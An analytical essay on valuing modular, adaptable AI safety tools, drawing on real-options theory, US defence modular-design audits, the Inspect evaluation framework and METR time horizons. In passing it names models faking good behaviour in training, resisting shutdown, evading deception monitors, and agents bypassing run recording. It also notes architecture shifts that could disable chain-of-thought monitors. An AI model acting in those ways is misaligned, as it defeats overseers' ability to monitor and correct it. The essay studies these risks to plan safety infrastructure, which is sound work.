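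The flexible design starts with four floors, on footings and columns strong enough to carry more. The stronger structure adds 5%, or about $0.7 million, to the construction cost. The owner adds a floor whenever demand has exceeded capacity for two years in a row. This flexibility raises the expected value to $5.12 million and cuts the worst loss in the simulation from $24.7 million to $12.6 million. Building smaller would not achieve this on its own, since a fixed five-floor garage is worth only $2.94 million.

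Designers of safety tools can easily make the same mistake. If they design a tool for the most likely paradigm and leave out the futures in which it fails, they will overestimate how well it does on average. The garage is an unusually easy case, though, because its designers knew that more cars would require more floors, even if they didn't know how many cars would come. Strong columns made it possible to add those floors, but would have been wasted if shoppers had started arriving by train.

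### Two evaluation suites

An invented example applies this to safety infrastructure. A developer can build a rigid evaluation suite for 10 units of money, and will have to rebuild it for another 10 if the paradigm shifts. A modular suite, with replaceable parts and fixed rules for connecting them, costs 13 and takes only 3 to adapt after a shift. If the probability of a shift is *p*, the modular suite is cheaper on average when

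13 + 3*p* < 10 + 10*p*,

which means that *p* has to exceed 3/7, or about 43%.

That calculation assumes that the interface, the rules by which the parts connect, survives every shift. If half of all shifts break it, and the modular suite then also costs 10 to rebuild, the suite's average cost after a shift rises from 3 to 6.5, and *p* has to exceed 6/7, or about 86%.

| Chance of a shift | Rigid suite | Modular suite, interface always survives | Modular suite, half of shifts break the interface |
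| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 12.0 | 13.6 | 14.3 |
| 50% | 15.0 | 14.5 | 16.25 |
| 80% | 18.0 | 15.4 | 18.2 |
| 100% | 20.0 | 16.0 | 19.5 |

The modular suite costs 3 units more than the rigid one if no shift comes or if a shift breaks the interface. It costs 4 units less if a shift comes and the interface survives. The modular suite is therefore cheaper on average only if the probability of a shift that the interface survives exceeds 3/7. Someone could be nearly certain that AI methods will change and still be right to buy the rigid suite, because if more than 4/7 of shifts break the interface, the modular suite loses money on average even when a shift is certain.

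The timing and number of shifts also matter. If the shift is three years away and money earns 10% a year, the saving of 7 on adaptation is worth about 5.3 today, which raises the first threshold from 43% to 57%. But a long-lived suite might go through several shifts. If two shifts both left the interface intact, the rigid suite would cost 30 in total and the modular one 19.

Modularity therefore helps only if the designers held the right thing fixed. For instance, an interpretability tool might request "the activations at layer 12". This works in an ordinary transformer, where each layer runs once for each fragment of text. In a model with recurrent depth, the same layer may run dozens of times, so the request no longer identifies a single set of numbers. Engineers would have to revisit every module that relied on it, however neatly they had separated the modules. The same change would not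 affect an automatic check of whether a program passes its tests.

The extra 3 units may also bring benefits besides protection against shifts. *Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems* (Baldwin and Clark, 2006) says modular design serves to make complexity manageable, let people work in parallel, and accommodate future uncertainty. If parallel work saves the developer 1 unit while it builds the suite, the effective premium falls to 2 and the first threshold drops to 2/7. A developer might well choose a modular suite for reasons like this without a view on the next paradigm.

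### Each module as an option

The two-suite example treats adaptation as a repair, but replaceable parts also let designers improve a system one part at a time. *Design Rules, Volume 1* (Baldwin and Clark, 2000) makes this its central idea. It argues that the computer industry grew and innovated so fast because it built complex products from smaller subsystems that separate teams could design independently.

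Gamba and Fusari (2009), in *Valuing modularity as a real option*, who extend this work, define a module as a cluster of design choices that depend strongly on one another and hardly at all on choices elsewhere. Design rules are the requirements that every module has to meet to stay compatible with the rest. Within them, designers can make six kinds of move:

- splitting a system into modules
- substituting a better version of a module
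- augmenting the system with a new module
- excluding modules, to start with a minimal system that can grow later
- inversion, which takes a feature that several modules repeat and makes it a shared one
- porting a module so that it works in other systems

The value of splitting a system comes from being able to keep good redesigns and discard bad ones. Suppose a team redesigns an entire system once, and the change in its value follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of *σ*. If the team keeps the new version only when it is better, the expected gain is *σ*/√(2π), or about 0.4*σ*.

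Now split the system into *n* independent modules and hold the total variance fixed, so that each module has a variance of *σ*²/*n* and a standard deviation of *σ*/√*n*. The team redesigns each module once and keeps each new version only if it beats the old one. Each module brings an expected gain of 0.4*σ*/√*n*, and adding up all *n* of them gives

*n* × 0.4*σ*/√*n* = 0.4*σ*√*n*.

Four modules therefore double the expected gain and nine triple it. Modules let the team accept a good set of tasks while rejecting a bad scoring program, whereas with a single undivided system it would have to accept or reject both.

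This gain is before costs. Clark and Baldwin (2002), in *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, add up the net option values of the modules and then subtract the cost of creating the modular architecture. In their model, a module's option value depends partly on the cost of running independent design experiments and on how visible the module is to the rest of the system. In an evaluation suite, the scoring rule for one task is nearly invisible to the other parts, so a team can replace it easily. The format in which the harness passes on a model's actions is visible to every task, and changing it could mean editing all of them.

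Even a modest amount of extra work per module can cancel the gain from splitting a system. If *σ* is 10, redesigning the undivided system brings an expected gain of about 4. If each module in a split system adds 0.5 in interface work and compatibility testing, the best number of modules is about 16, with a net gain of about 8. If each module adds 1, the best number is four and the net gain is about 4, no better than leaving the system whole.

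Designers can also divide a system too finely. *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* describes a simulation in which excessively small modules caused designs to cycle without improving. Too much integration slowed adaptation and could lock in an inferior design, but extreme modularity could prevent adaptation altogether.

Some systems work only if every part works. Baldwin (2017), in *Explaining the Vertical-to-Horizontal Transition in the Computer Industry*, contrasts platforms, which gain from more options and more risk, with production lines, which are limited by their slowest step. Adding a step to a production line, or making one step less predictable, tends to lower its expected output unless managers work to remove the bottleneck. An evaluation suite is like a platform because engineers can replace its tasks freely, but it is also like a production line because a test result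 requires access to the model, a working harness, a secure environment and a valid score. If each of these has an independent 90% chance of surviving a shift, the chance that all four survive is about 66%.

IBM's System/360 computers of the 1960s show what a well-chosen interface can achieve. IBM decided that all the processors in the range would run the same programs, so customers could upgrade their hardware without rewriting their software. Other companies then began, without IBM's permission, to sell devices that plugged into its machines. By 1980 more than 200 firms had entered the industry, and 80% of them made modules rather than whole systems. The processors changed a great deal over those years, but the compatibility rule kept the software useful.

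Baldwin's retrospective article *Design rules* (2023) explains why few people adopted the book's methods. To find a system's real modules, someone has to list every design task and trace which tasks depend on which, usually by interviewing the people who do them. Few companies think this is worth the expense, so they find hidden dependencies when they cause bugs. The more important problem here is that nobody can trace the dependencies of a system that has no detailed design or working prototype. Safety engineers can map how their tools depend on today's transformers, but they can't do the same for an architecture that doesn't exist yet, so they have to guess which interface will survive.

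### How well the theory fits AI safety

The formal methods for pricing options rely on markets. Pindyck's main technique values an investment by finding a traded asset, or a mix of assets, whose price moves exactly in step with the project's value. This works for an oil field, but no traded asset tracks the value of knowing whether a model is deceiving its users. An analyst can still compare strategies directly, as in the widget example, but Pindyck notes that there is then no theory for determining the correct discount rate. De Neufville and colleagues think these methods fit poorly even in ordinary engineering, where figures such as volatility have no obvious counterpart, so they offer a spreadsheet instead. But the spreadsheet also requires revenues, which their garage example has because a garage charges its customers.

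*Real Options Analysis*, a review of the field's competing methods, found that their proponents rarely discuss their assumptions, or the evidence for them, explicitly. A precise option value for a safety tool would therefore deserve suspicion. The two-suite example avoids this problem by assuming that the developer will want a working suite whatever happens, so only the costs need comparing. Comparing only costs is reasonable for routine tests, but not if the modular suite is also better or worse at catching dangerous behaviour.

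The probabilities are also unknown, but this matters less than it might seem, because judging whether a shift that leaves the interface intact is likelier than the break-even figure of 3/7 is easier than estimating its exact probability. Even that judgment may be disputed. If reasonable people put the chance of such a shift anywhere between 20% and 70%, the modular suite could lose 1.6 units on average or save 1.9. Reducing the premium for modularity might then be more useful than looking for better forecasts. If the premium fell from 3 to 1, the threshold would drop to 1/7, and nearly all of them could agree on the modular suite.

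The literature on real options is often about the value of waiting, which is the part that applies least well to safety infrastructure. In the two-suite example, a developer could wait until the paradigm settles and then pay 10 for a suite that fits. With a 50% chance of a shift, building the modular suite now costs 14.5 on average, so waiting saves 4.5, but nobody would be running the tests in the meantime. If those tests are worth more than 4.5, perhaps because they might stop the release of a dangerous model, the developer should build now. This corresponds to a high *δ* in the McDonald and Siegel model. As *δ* grows, the threshold for investing falls towards the cost of the project, and the ordinary rule of comparing value with cost works again. So for safety tools that people need today, the options to expand and to switch are probably worth more than the option to wait.

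The logic of waiting does apply to some of the decisions that safety tools are meant to inform. A company that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies, so publication is irreversible in Pindyck's sense. If three more months of testing could change the decision, the company gives up a valuable option by publishing today, even if it expects the benefits to exceed the harms.

An option is also useless to someone who doesn't notice that it's time to use it. The garage owner can see that the garage is full, but a safety tool can fail without any visible sign. Let *d* be the probability that the developer notices the failure. The developer won't repair a suite that seems to work, so it saves money on adaptation only when it notices the problem, and the break-even condition becomes *pd* > 3/7. If the developer would notice only half of all shifts, *p* must exceed 6/7 even when the interface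 always survives. This calculation leaves out the harm from relying on a broken tool. It might therefore be worth spending part of a flexibility budget on checks that reveal when a tool has stopped working.

The square-root result also assumes that a team can tell which version of a module is better. If the team judges by an imperfect test whose results have a correlation of *c* with the true improvement, the expected gain shrinks to *c* × 0.4*σ*√*n*. A correlation of 0.5 cancels the whole benefit of splitting a system into four modules. Computer designers could measure whether a new disk drive was faster than the old one, but a safety team often can't be sure that a new deception monitor catches more deception, because both monitors might miss the cases that matter most.

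### Tools that fail together

Both the square-root result and the usual case for having several safety tools assume that the parts succeed or fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) shows how much this assumption matters. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, the chance that all of them fail together is one in ten billion when their failures are independent, but 10% when they all fail in exactly the same conditions. In the second case, a single technique that fails 1% of the time would be safer than all ten.

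Even a small weakness common to all the techniques can account for most of the risk of total failure. Suppose the ten techniques are independent except that a change of paradigm, with a 1% chance of happening, would disable all of them. The chance of total failure is then at least 1%, and adding more techniques with the same weakness would not bring it below that.

Dung and Mai examined which of seven conditions might defeat each of seven alignment techniques. For example, models might learn early in training to fake good behaviour, or judging an answer might turn out to be not much easier than producing it. Among the cheapest techniques, training on human ratings was vulnerable to five of the conditions, and training on ratings from another AI and using a weak supervisor to train a stronger model were each vulnerable to six. Their vulnerabilities overlapped almost completely because all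 three techniques depend on the same sequence of pretraining followed by fine-tuning and feedback.

Debate and representation engineering, which work differently from each other, were a more promising pair. In debate, AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. Representation engineering finds and adjusts the internal activity that corresponds to concepts such as honesty. In Dung and Mai's table, the only condition under which both clearly fail is dangerous generalisation from alignment training. But nobody has shown that the two can be combined in a leading system, and the table depends on judgement throughout. For example, Dung and Mai list iterated amplification in the table as resistant to both deception and collusion between AI systems, but write in the accompanying discussion that it may be prone to both. They call their analysis exploratory. They also leave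 out safety evaluations, so their analysis applies to most safety infrastructure only by analogy.

The analogy is worryingly close. A move to recurrent depth could simultaneously disable every monitor and evaluation that reads the chain of thought and break interpretability tools that refer to layers by number. Training methods that need less compute could weaken both compute thresholds and systems for tracking large clusters of chips.

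Correlation reduces the gains from modular design as well. With *n* modules and a correlation of *ρ* between the results of redesigning any two of them, the expected gain is

0.4*σ* × √{*n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]}.

Splitting the system into four modules doubles the gain when *ρ* is zero, raises it by only about 26% when *ρ* is 0.5, and does not raise it at all when *ρ* is 1.

Dung and Mai recommend keeping some alignment methods in reserve so that developers can switch if conditions change. If models began to resist being shut down, for instance, developers could turn to a training method designed to make that less likely. Dung and Mai don't estimate the value of this option, but it depends partly on whether the backup fails in the same futures as the main method. Suppose a team's main monitor will fail in 20% of possible futures. One backup fails in only 10% of futures, but the main monitor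 fails in all of those too. Another fails in 30%, independently of the main monitor. The first backup would leave the team without a working monitor in 10% of futures, and the second, though less reliable, in only 6%.

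## The record of modular design in long-lived weapons programmes

Formulas for the value of flexibility can't show whether organisations will pay for it, or keep paying when budgets tighten. Weapons programmes provide some evidence, because a ship or aircraft can serve for decades while its electronics go out of date within years. The US armed forces have tried for about 30 years to plan for this by building weapons from replaceable parts with published interfaces, a policy now called the modular open systems approach (MOSA). A submarine sonar programme benefited greatly from it. Most other programmes provide less evidence, because hardly anyone compared the costs of the approach with its benefits.

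### How the approach works

A guidebook from the Department of Defense (2025) gives programme offices five planning steps: set objectives, divide the system into modules, identify the interfaces between them, define those interfaces, and standardise them. The U.S. Navy's *Naval Modular Open System Approach Guidebook* advises engineers to put functions that depend heavily on one another in the same module and to keep the connections between modules loose. In the Army's Precision Strike Missile, for example, guidance, propulsion and payload are separate components.

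A weapon can have thousands of interfaces, and standardising them all would cost too much. *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), recommends open standards for the most important ones. These connect modules that are likely to change, often fail or need replacing, or have to work with other systems.

Engineers then describe each chosen interface in enough detail for another company to build to it. The description covers the physical connection (such as a plug or a pattern of bolts), the protocol for exchanging signals, and the content of the messages, including their units and format. The U.S. Navy calls an interface open only if the companies concerned can obtain the specification, a consensus process governs it, and there is a way to test compliance. A format that a supplier simply publishes on its own doesn't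 qualify, since that supplier may be the only company able to compete using it.

The government also needs the legal right to give the specification to a rival supplier. If no suitable open standard exists, the programme has to obtain data rights from the original contractor. It doesn't need the contractor's trade secrets, because a buyer can replace a module if it knows what the module does and how it connects. The Navy compares this to a light bulb, which has to fit a standard socket and produce light at 120 volts. Manufacturers could replace the tungsten filament with light-emitting diodes, and people could keep their lamps, because the socket standard did not depend on how the bulb made light. An interpretability tool that reads "the activations at layer 12" depends on the model's internal design, which is more like the filament than the socket.

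Next, the programme checks that each module conforms to the standard, because a supplier could otherwise add private extensions that make its part hard to replace. Engineers can then replace modules one at a time as better ones appear. The Navy accepts that this work may not be worthwhile for a system with less than five years left and few planned changes.

Congress made MOSA compulsory in two stages. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2017 covered major programmes that entered technology or system development after 1 January 2019, and the act for 2021 extended the requirement to all other defence acquisition programmes. The rules, in sections 4401 to 4403 of Title 10 of the US Code, require MOSA "to the maximum extent practicable", which leaves programmes considerable discretion. Before a major programme enters system development, a senior official must determine in writing either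 that the programme has clearly defined interfaces and has arranged to get the necessary rights, or that MOSA is not practicable.

The regulations on data rights have taken much longer. Congress called for them in laws passed in 2011, 2016 and 2021. The department started work in 2012 and was still drafting a combined rule in October 2024. Officials blamed the complexity of the subject, changes in the law and a three-year freeze that the department and industry had agreed on. Contractors also objected that the department wanted more rights than it needed.

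### What the auditors found

GAO examined 20 programmes that began after Congress passed the first of these requirements. Nine were major programmes, and eleven used a faster route meant to finish rapid prototyping or fielding within five years. Fourteen programmes, five major and nine on the faster route, reported using MOSA to at least some extent. The fourteen included all six Army programmes.

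The figure of 14 may make adoption look more thorough than it was. GAO relied on the programmes' own reports and did not check their designs for technical compliance. Some programmes had planned a whole system around competitive upgrades, while others mainly wanted to connect with other equipment. The Navy's Constellation-class frigate counted as using MOSA, but its planning documents left out the key elements GAO looked for, such as a list of the ship's major replaceable components. Only four programmes specified a minimum set of such components in their requests for proposals.

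None of the 20 programmes could show GAO a formal analysis of the costs and benefits. Officials who decided against MOSA said that it would raise development costs, delay the weapon or bring too little benefit. Some had to work with an existing proprietary design, and others lacked money or data rights. They mostly considered the cost of acquiring a weapon, which may be only 30% of what it costs over its life. Most of the rest goes on operating and maintaining it, where MOSA is supposed to save money. But the programmes that adopted MOSA hadn't done the analysis either, so the audit can't establish that they chose correctly.

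Officials in the Pentagon offices responsible for acquisition and engineering told GAO they knew of no widely accepted method for estimating these costs and benefits. They had not made developing one a priority because they had a lot of other MOSA work. The department did have some relevant research to draw on. A list printed with Boudreau's 2006 conference summary of the sonar programme shows that the Naval Postgraduate School had sponsored real-options studies of shipyard planning and investment portfolio selection. But the two analyses of MOSA that officials gave GAO were an unvalidated consultant's study and work from a graduate programme.

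The department agreed with all 14 of GAO's recommendations. By August 2026, GAO had closed three of them.

| What GAO recommended | Who had to act | Status by August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Develop a method for comparing costs and benefits | Department of Defense | Open |
| Check that programme documents cover the required MOSA planning | Air Force, Army, Navy | Army closed, the other two open |
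| Set up formal coordination between programmes | Air Force, Army, Navy | All open |
| Identify the money and expertise needed | Air Force, Army, Navy | All open |
| Add MOSA to the policy for the faster acquisition route | Department of Defense | Open |
| Issue complete guidance | Department of Defense, Navy, Air Force | Air Force open, the other two closed |

All three closed recommendations ended with the publication of a guidebook. The ones that require new methods, staff or coordination are still open, although the Army and Air Force expect to finish theirs by March 2027. The department's own guidebook tells programmes to compare costs and benefits but gives no specific method for doing so. In June 2026 a department representative told GAO that the department was not currently pursuing such a method and was concentrating on making MOSA a core part of contract solicitations. The representative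 also said the department planned to stop setting MOSA requirements in policy. Instead, its acquisition leaders would make clear that they expected every programme to use MOSA, and specialists would work out the details.

In two cases GAO studied, strong direction from senior officials overcame worries about cost and delay. But a leader's expectation is easier to drop than a written rule, and it doesn't help a programme decide how much modularity is worth buying.

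### A sonar system with replaceable computers

In the mid-1990s, foreign submarines became much quieter and the US Navy lost its advantage in detecting them. A conventional development programme could take more than ten years, and the Navy had neither the time nor the money for one. *Acoustic Rapid COTS Insertion* (Boudreau, 2006) describes the Navy's alternative, which centred on running the sonar on commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) processors that it could keep replacing.

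The Navy kept the submarines' existing sensors and replaced the central processors. *Acoustic Rapid COTS Insertion AN/BQQ-10(V) Sonar System* describes plans to install the new system on more than 60 submarines. Engineers put a layer of software called middleware between the processors and the sonar programs, so the programs could run on different processors and the Navy could update hardware and software on separate schedules. The Navy developed new software every year and selected new processors every two years. An individual submarine could get new software every two years and new processors every four.

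The old sonar was not modular, so converting it caused some inconvenience. In the first converted version, operators could use the towed array, a string of underwater microphones pulled behind the submarine, from only one display station, whereas before they could use any of several.

Defence contractors, small companies, universities and government laboratories all contributed improvements. To choose between them, the Navy ran competing versions on data recorded during real operations, and other specialists reviewed the results. This gave the Navy a reasonably good way to tell whether a new module was better than the old one. Being able to replace modules is much less useful without such a test.

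Operators' average detection success rate on the towed array rose from 23% with the old system to 49% with the 1998 software and 87% with the 2000 version. False alarms fell by about 40%, and detections came an average of 27 minutes earlier. Processing costs fell to one-sixtieth of their previous level. A preliminary Navy comparison using ten years of data found that the cost of developing, producing and maintaining the sonar had fallen by a factor of nearly five.

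Not all of these savings came from modularity, because the Navy was also replacing specially developed processors with commercial ones and opening the work to many more competitors. Boudreau relies partly on interviews with participants, and asks whether the programme succeeded because of an unusual group of leaders. But the middleware probably mattered a good deal, because without it each new generation of commercial processors could have forced the Navy to rewrite its sonar programs.

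The Navy's traditional operational tests examined the whole system, and Boudreau reports that they became a major burden on a programme that changed every year. The Navy deployed some versions before testing them adequately in operation. The upgrades also needed steady funding for research, purchases and support, whereas a conventional programme spends most of its research money before production starts.

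The programme continued long after the crisis its founders faced. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to provide more upgrades for submarine sonar signal processing* (2018) reports a $33.8 million Navy order for another round of hardware and software.

### A bomber's radar and two related missiles

The Air Force's B-52 bomber is almost 70 years old, and a programme to give it a modern radar entered development in 2021. GAO reports that the programme first planned to use a modular open systems approach (MOSA) so that the radar could accept new technology through 2050 and beyond. The Air Force then told the programme to save money by using a radar already in production for several other aircraft. Officials estimated that opening up this radar's design would cost $40 million to $60 million. After an informal analysis, they decided that they couldn't afford it and that the work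 might delay the radar. They did use open interfaces for the displays and for a system that distributes information. The programme still fell ten months behind schedule, partly because of test failures.

The programme never formally estimated the savings from an open design, but a rough calculation with invented figures shows that the right decision depends on their size. Suppose an open design would save $30 million on each of two upgrades, ten and twenty years from now. At a 3% discount rate, those savings are worth about $39 million today, slightly less than the lowest estimate of the extra cost. If each upgrade saved $50 million, the total would be worth about $65 million, more than the highest estimate.

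The Navy and Air Force are adapting two missiles from the same earlier weapon, the AGM-88E. The Navy's version, the AARGM-ER, did not use a modular open systems approach (MOSA). Officials said they had too little money to do so, but they could not recall whether anyone had made a business case. Because the programme did not obtain the necessary data rights, upgrades may take longer, and fewer companies will be able to compete for the work.

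The Air Force team working on the other missile, the Stand-in Attack Weapon, also started with a cheap option, which was to repackage the Navy's systems to fit inside an F-35A fighter. Air Force leaders refused because engineers would have to adapt every later upgrade to a proprietary design. They told the team to obtain the interface rights and follow a common standard, the Weapon Open System Architecture (WOSA). The team requested and received funding for this, which the Navy programme did not. Officials expect MOSA to make development slower and more expensive but later changes much quicker and cheaper. The comparison is good evidence that leadership and money affect what a programme chooses, but it can't show which choice was better until both missiles have gone through some upgrades.

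Decisions made in a prototype can also limit what a later team can do. The Navy's Conventional Prompt Strike missile inherited its hypersonic section from an earlier prototype that had not used a modular open systems approach. Officials wanted the weapon urgently and decided there was no time to change this under the contract they awarded in December 2018. They now plan to make later versions more modular, which may require expensive redesign.

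Some refusals seem more reasonable. The Space Force's Weather System Follow-on will have only two satellites, and officials saw little point in paying for replaceable parts when upgrades after launch would be too expensive. They would have been buying an option they never expected to use. Pentagon engineering officials replied that other satellite programmes might reuse the components, but a single programme has little reason to pay for that benefit.

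### How much to standardise

Published interfaces can be too strict as well as too loose. Sanders (2026), in *Architecting Affordable Mass*, studied this problem in guided munitions and related systems. Sanders works for a Pentagon unit that tries to speed up weapons production, and wanted to know whether modular design helps to make more munitions faster. The study identifies seven ways it might:

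- letting suppliers compete to make each module
- reusing parts in several programmes
- opening up existing weapons one part at a time
- designing modules that are easy to manufacture
- combining demand so that several suppliers can stay in business
- keeping more than one maker of the complete weapon
- acquiring the right to bring in extra manufacturers in an emergency

The government could agree in advance on a licence that lets another factory make a component, then use it only if war or a shortage requires it. Such a licence is a real option in the strict sense. The ordinary modular open systems approach (MOSA) doesn't provide this, because knowing how a part connects is not enough to manufacture a copy. Sanders found companies reluctant to grant such rights. Programmes that got them had paid for the development directly or put competitive pressure on the supplier.

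The Air Force Research Laboratory and an industry group began developing WOSA in 2014. Its designers started with a fairly rigid approach, but later decided to standardise mainly the logical content of messages and let suppliers choose much of the hardware and transmission method. This made the standard suitable for many more weapons. The trade-off is that two programmes can comply with it in different ways and struggle to share components.

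Sanders also found that the right degree of detail depends on the weapon. A cheap missile can use standard commercial network connections and divide almost all its hardware into modules. Designers have less freedom with a faster missile that has to withstand more extreme temperatures. The Army has had trouble making the insides of small drones modular, and may concentrate on how the drones connect to launchers and control systems.

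Sanders's evidence is early and comes from people who were still experimenting. The main text cites more than 18 interviews, but an appendix describes six guided conversations. The ratings of how much each method helps are Sanders's own judgements, and production was usually a secondary concern for the programmes. The study's best success story is a family of uncrewed combat aircraft that went from contract through development in 14 months. This shows that development can be fast, but not yet whether the interfaces will last for decades.

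### What carries over to AI safety

The lesson about timing is the easiest to apply. Sanders and GAO both found that modular design is easiest at the start, before the buyer has lost its bargaining power and other parts depend on the first design. The Navy successfully converted its sonar programme later, but it did so in a crisis and had to accept a temporary loss of function. A safety team that expects to keep a tool for several years should therefore decide early which parts depend on a particular kind of model, and keep them separate from the rest.

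Ownership matters for similar reasons. An outside evaluator whose tests work only through one developer's private software is in much the same position as the Navy's AARGM-ER programme. If the developer changes or withdraws that software, the evaluator may have no right to the information it needs to adapt its tests. An agreement made before testing starts could cover the format of the records, advance notice of changes, and permission to share the interface with another evaluator. The light-bulb principle suggests that evaluators could get much of this without asking for trade secrets. White-box tools are harder to provide for because they depend on details of how the model works.

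The defence record also suggests that funding for adaptability will be among the first things cut. *Sustained Innovation Through Composable Systems* (2025), which Guertin wrote with two co-authors after leaving the post of Navy acquisition chief, argues that programmes often start with good modular designs and then trade them away for small improvements in initial performance. When costs rise, managers fear cancellation and concentrate on the measures they will be judged on. The paper proposes making adaptability a measurable requirement that ranks at least as high as performance. Its argument rests on the co-authors' long experience rather than a systematic count of programmes, but GAO's cases fit it well. A funder of safety tools could similarly withhold the final instalment until a grantee shows that its evaluation suite runs on two very different models.

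The funder would also have to pay for maintenance. The sonar stayed useful because the Navy kept buying new processors and software, and a modular evaluation suite will also go out of date if nobody updates it. Each update needs to be tested with the rest of the suite. If an AI evaluator replaces its tasks, scoring program and harness on separate schedules, every part may pass its own checks while the combined result no longer measures what it used to.

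Weapons programmes differ from AI in who controls the design. The Pentagon decides what it will buy, so it can make an interface a condition of the contract, but it has had great difficulty getting its own programmes to comply. AI safety bodies usually have much less power. They don't commission the leading models, and a developer can change an architecture to make it cheaper or more capable without considering whether anyone's inspection tools will still work. A developer's own safety team is in a position closer to the Navy's, because its employer controls both the model and the tools, but it would have to persuade colleagues with other priorities.

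AI also changes in different ways from the sonar. The sonar's processors and software improved greatly, but its job was still to find submarines by sound, so recordings from earlier operations remained a fair test of it. A new kind of AI system may do things that no existing evaluation task measures. Military planners could also schedule new processors every two years, whereas an evaluator may learn about a new training method only when a model that uses it appears.

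Outside evaluators can still standardise their own side of the connection, much as the Army may do with its small drones. They can fix the format their software uses for tasks, actions and scores, and write a new adapter whenever a developer changes the model's side. That would protect tests of behaviour reasonably well, because developers' customers also need a stable way to send a model requests and receive its answers. Developers have much less commercial reason to keep access to activations stable, because few customers need to read them.

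## Evaluation suites in use

Outside evaluators have been fixing their side of the connection to AI models for several years, and their records show which parts of an evaluation suite last. A suite has five parts, illustrated here with a capture-the-flag challenge, a common test of hacking skill. The task is to find a string of text hidden on a computer. The environment is that computer, usually a simulated one that the tester can reset. The harness passes the model's commands to the computer, returns the results and stops the run at a set limit. Scoring checks whether the model's answer contains the hidden string. Interpretation uses the score to draw a conclusion about the world, such as whether the model could break into a company's network.

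### How Inspect keeps the parts separate

The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* is an open-source framework that lets evaluators write a test once and run it on models from more than 20 providers. An Inspect evaluation combines a dataset of questions and target answers, a solver that gets an answer from the model, and a scorer that compares the answer with the target. To test a different model, the evaluator changes one name in the command that starts the run.

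In an older introduction to the framework, the UK AI Security Institute used short stories about people moving objects between rooms, each followed by a question such as where somebody will look for a sweater. The solver prompted the model to reason step by step and answer, then to criticise its answer. A language model, by default the one being tested, marked the final answer. Reasoning models now work step by step without being told to, so an evaluator could drop that instruction without changing the stories or the marking.

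Agents, which use tools and take many actions in a row, took much more work to test. Evaluations were still divided into a dataset, a solver and a scorer, but the solver grew from a few prompts into a loop in which the model reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and continues. In one of Inspect's capture-the-flag examples, the agent can run shell commands and Python code, gets three attempts and has to finish within 30 messages. Inspect also gained rules for approving an agent's actions, and it can now connect to complete agents built elsewhere, such as Anthropic's Claude Code.

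The test environment changed the most. A question-and-answer test hardly needs one, but an agent runs code that nobody has checked, so it needs a sandbox. The UK AI Security Institute found that the available sandboxes were too limited. Some could run Python safely but didn't give the agent access to the internet or a file system. The institute built its own sandboxes as plug-ins, so evaluators can choose one to suit the test.

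All this software needs constant repair. The UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026) lists 11 releases of Inspect between 6 and 31 October 2026. Many of the fixes were to connections with other companies' products. For instance, requests to Perplexity's models failed after Perplexity moved the models to a new interface. One release also stopped agents' commands from bypassing the recording of the run, a problem that is unlikely to arise with a model that only answers questions.

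Some of the fixes could change scores. Inspect had been moving the text of certain prompts to after the images, and the institute warned that correcting this might shift baselines. Another fix stopped two scorers from giving full marks when the target answer reduced to an empty string. A modular design is supposed to avoid the need to rewrite tasks, and very little of this work required it.

### Measuring difficulty in human working time

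Most benchmarks report a percentage of correct answers, which means little once the questions change. METR instead measures models in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. A model then attempts each task several times, and METR records whether it passed. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. In a simplified form of the equation in METR's *Impact of modelling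 assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the curve is

*p* = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*],

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. A model with a 12-hour horizon and a *β* of 1 would succeed on 80% of three-hour tasks. With a *β* of 0.6, tasks would have to be as short as 1.2 hours for it to succeed 80% of the time.

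A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long the model works or could replace an employee. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's human testers also know as little about each project as a new hire would, so someone already familiar with it might finish much sooner.

The definition doesn't refer to how a model works, so the unit can survive a change in architecture or training. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives estimates ranging from 3.5 minutes for an early version of GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025. Reasoning models appeared between those two releases. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR had to modify its harness only slightly to test OpenAI's o1 and o1-preview, and it kept using the same unit.

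Time horizons are a less regular unit than they appear, because the time a task takes a human is only an indirect guide to how difficult it is for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This flat range applies to the systems Fithian studied, and a very different kind of system might have one at different task lengths.

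### How the tasks ran out

METR's tasks have lasted much less well than its unit of measurement. In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It had human timings for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. The extra tasks made the results more precise. For Opus 4.5, the top of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

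The improvement lasted less than a month. In February, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours and a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so the upper bound was 5.5 times the central estimate. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By March, Cotra thought this prediction was much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

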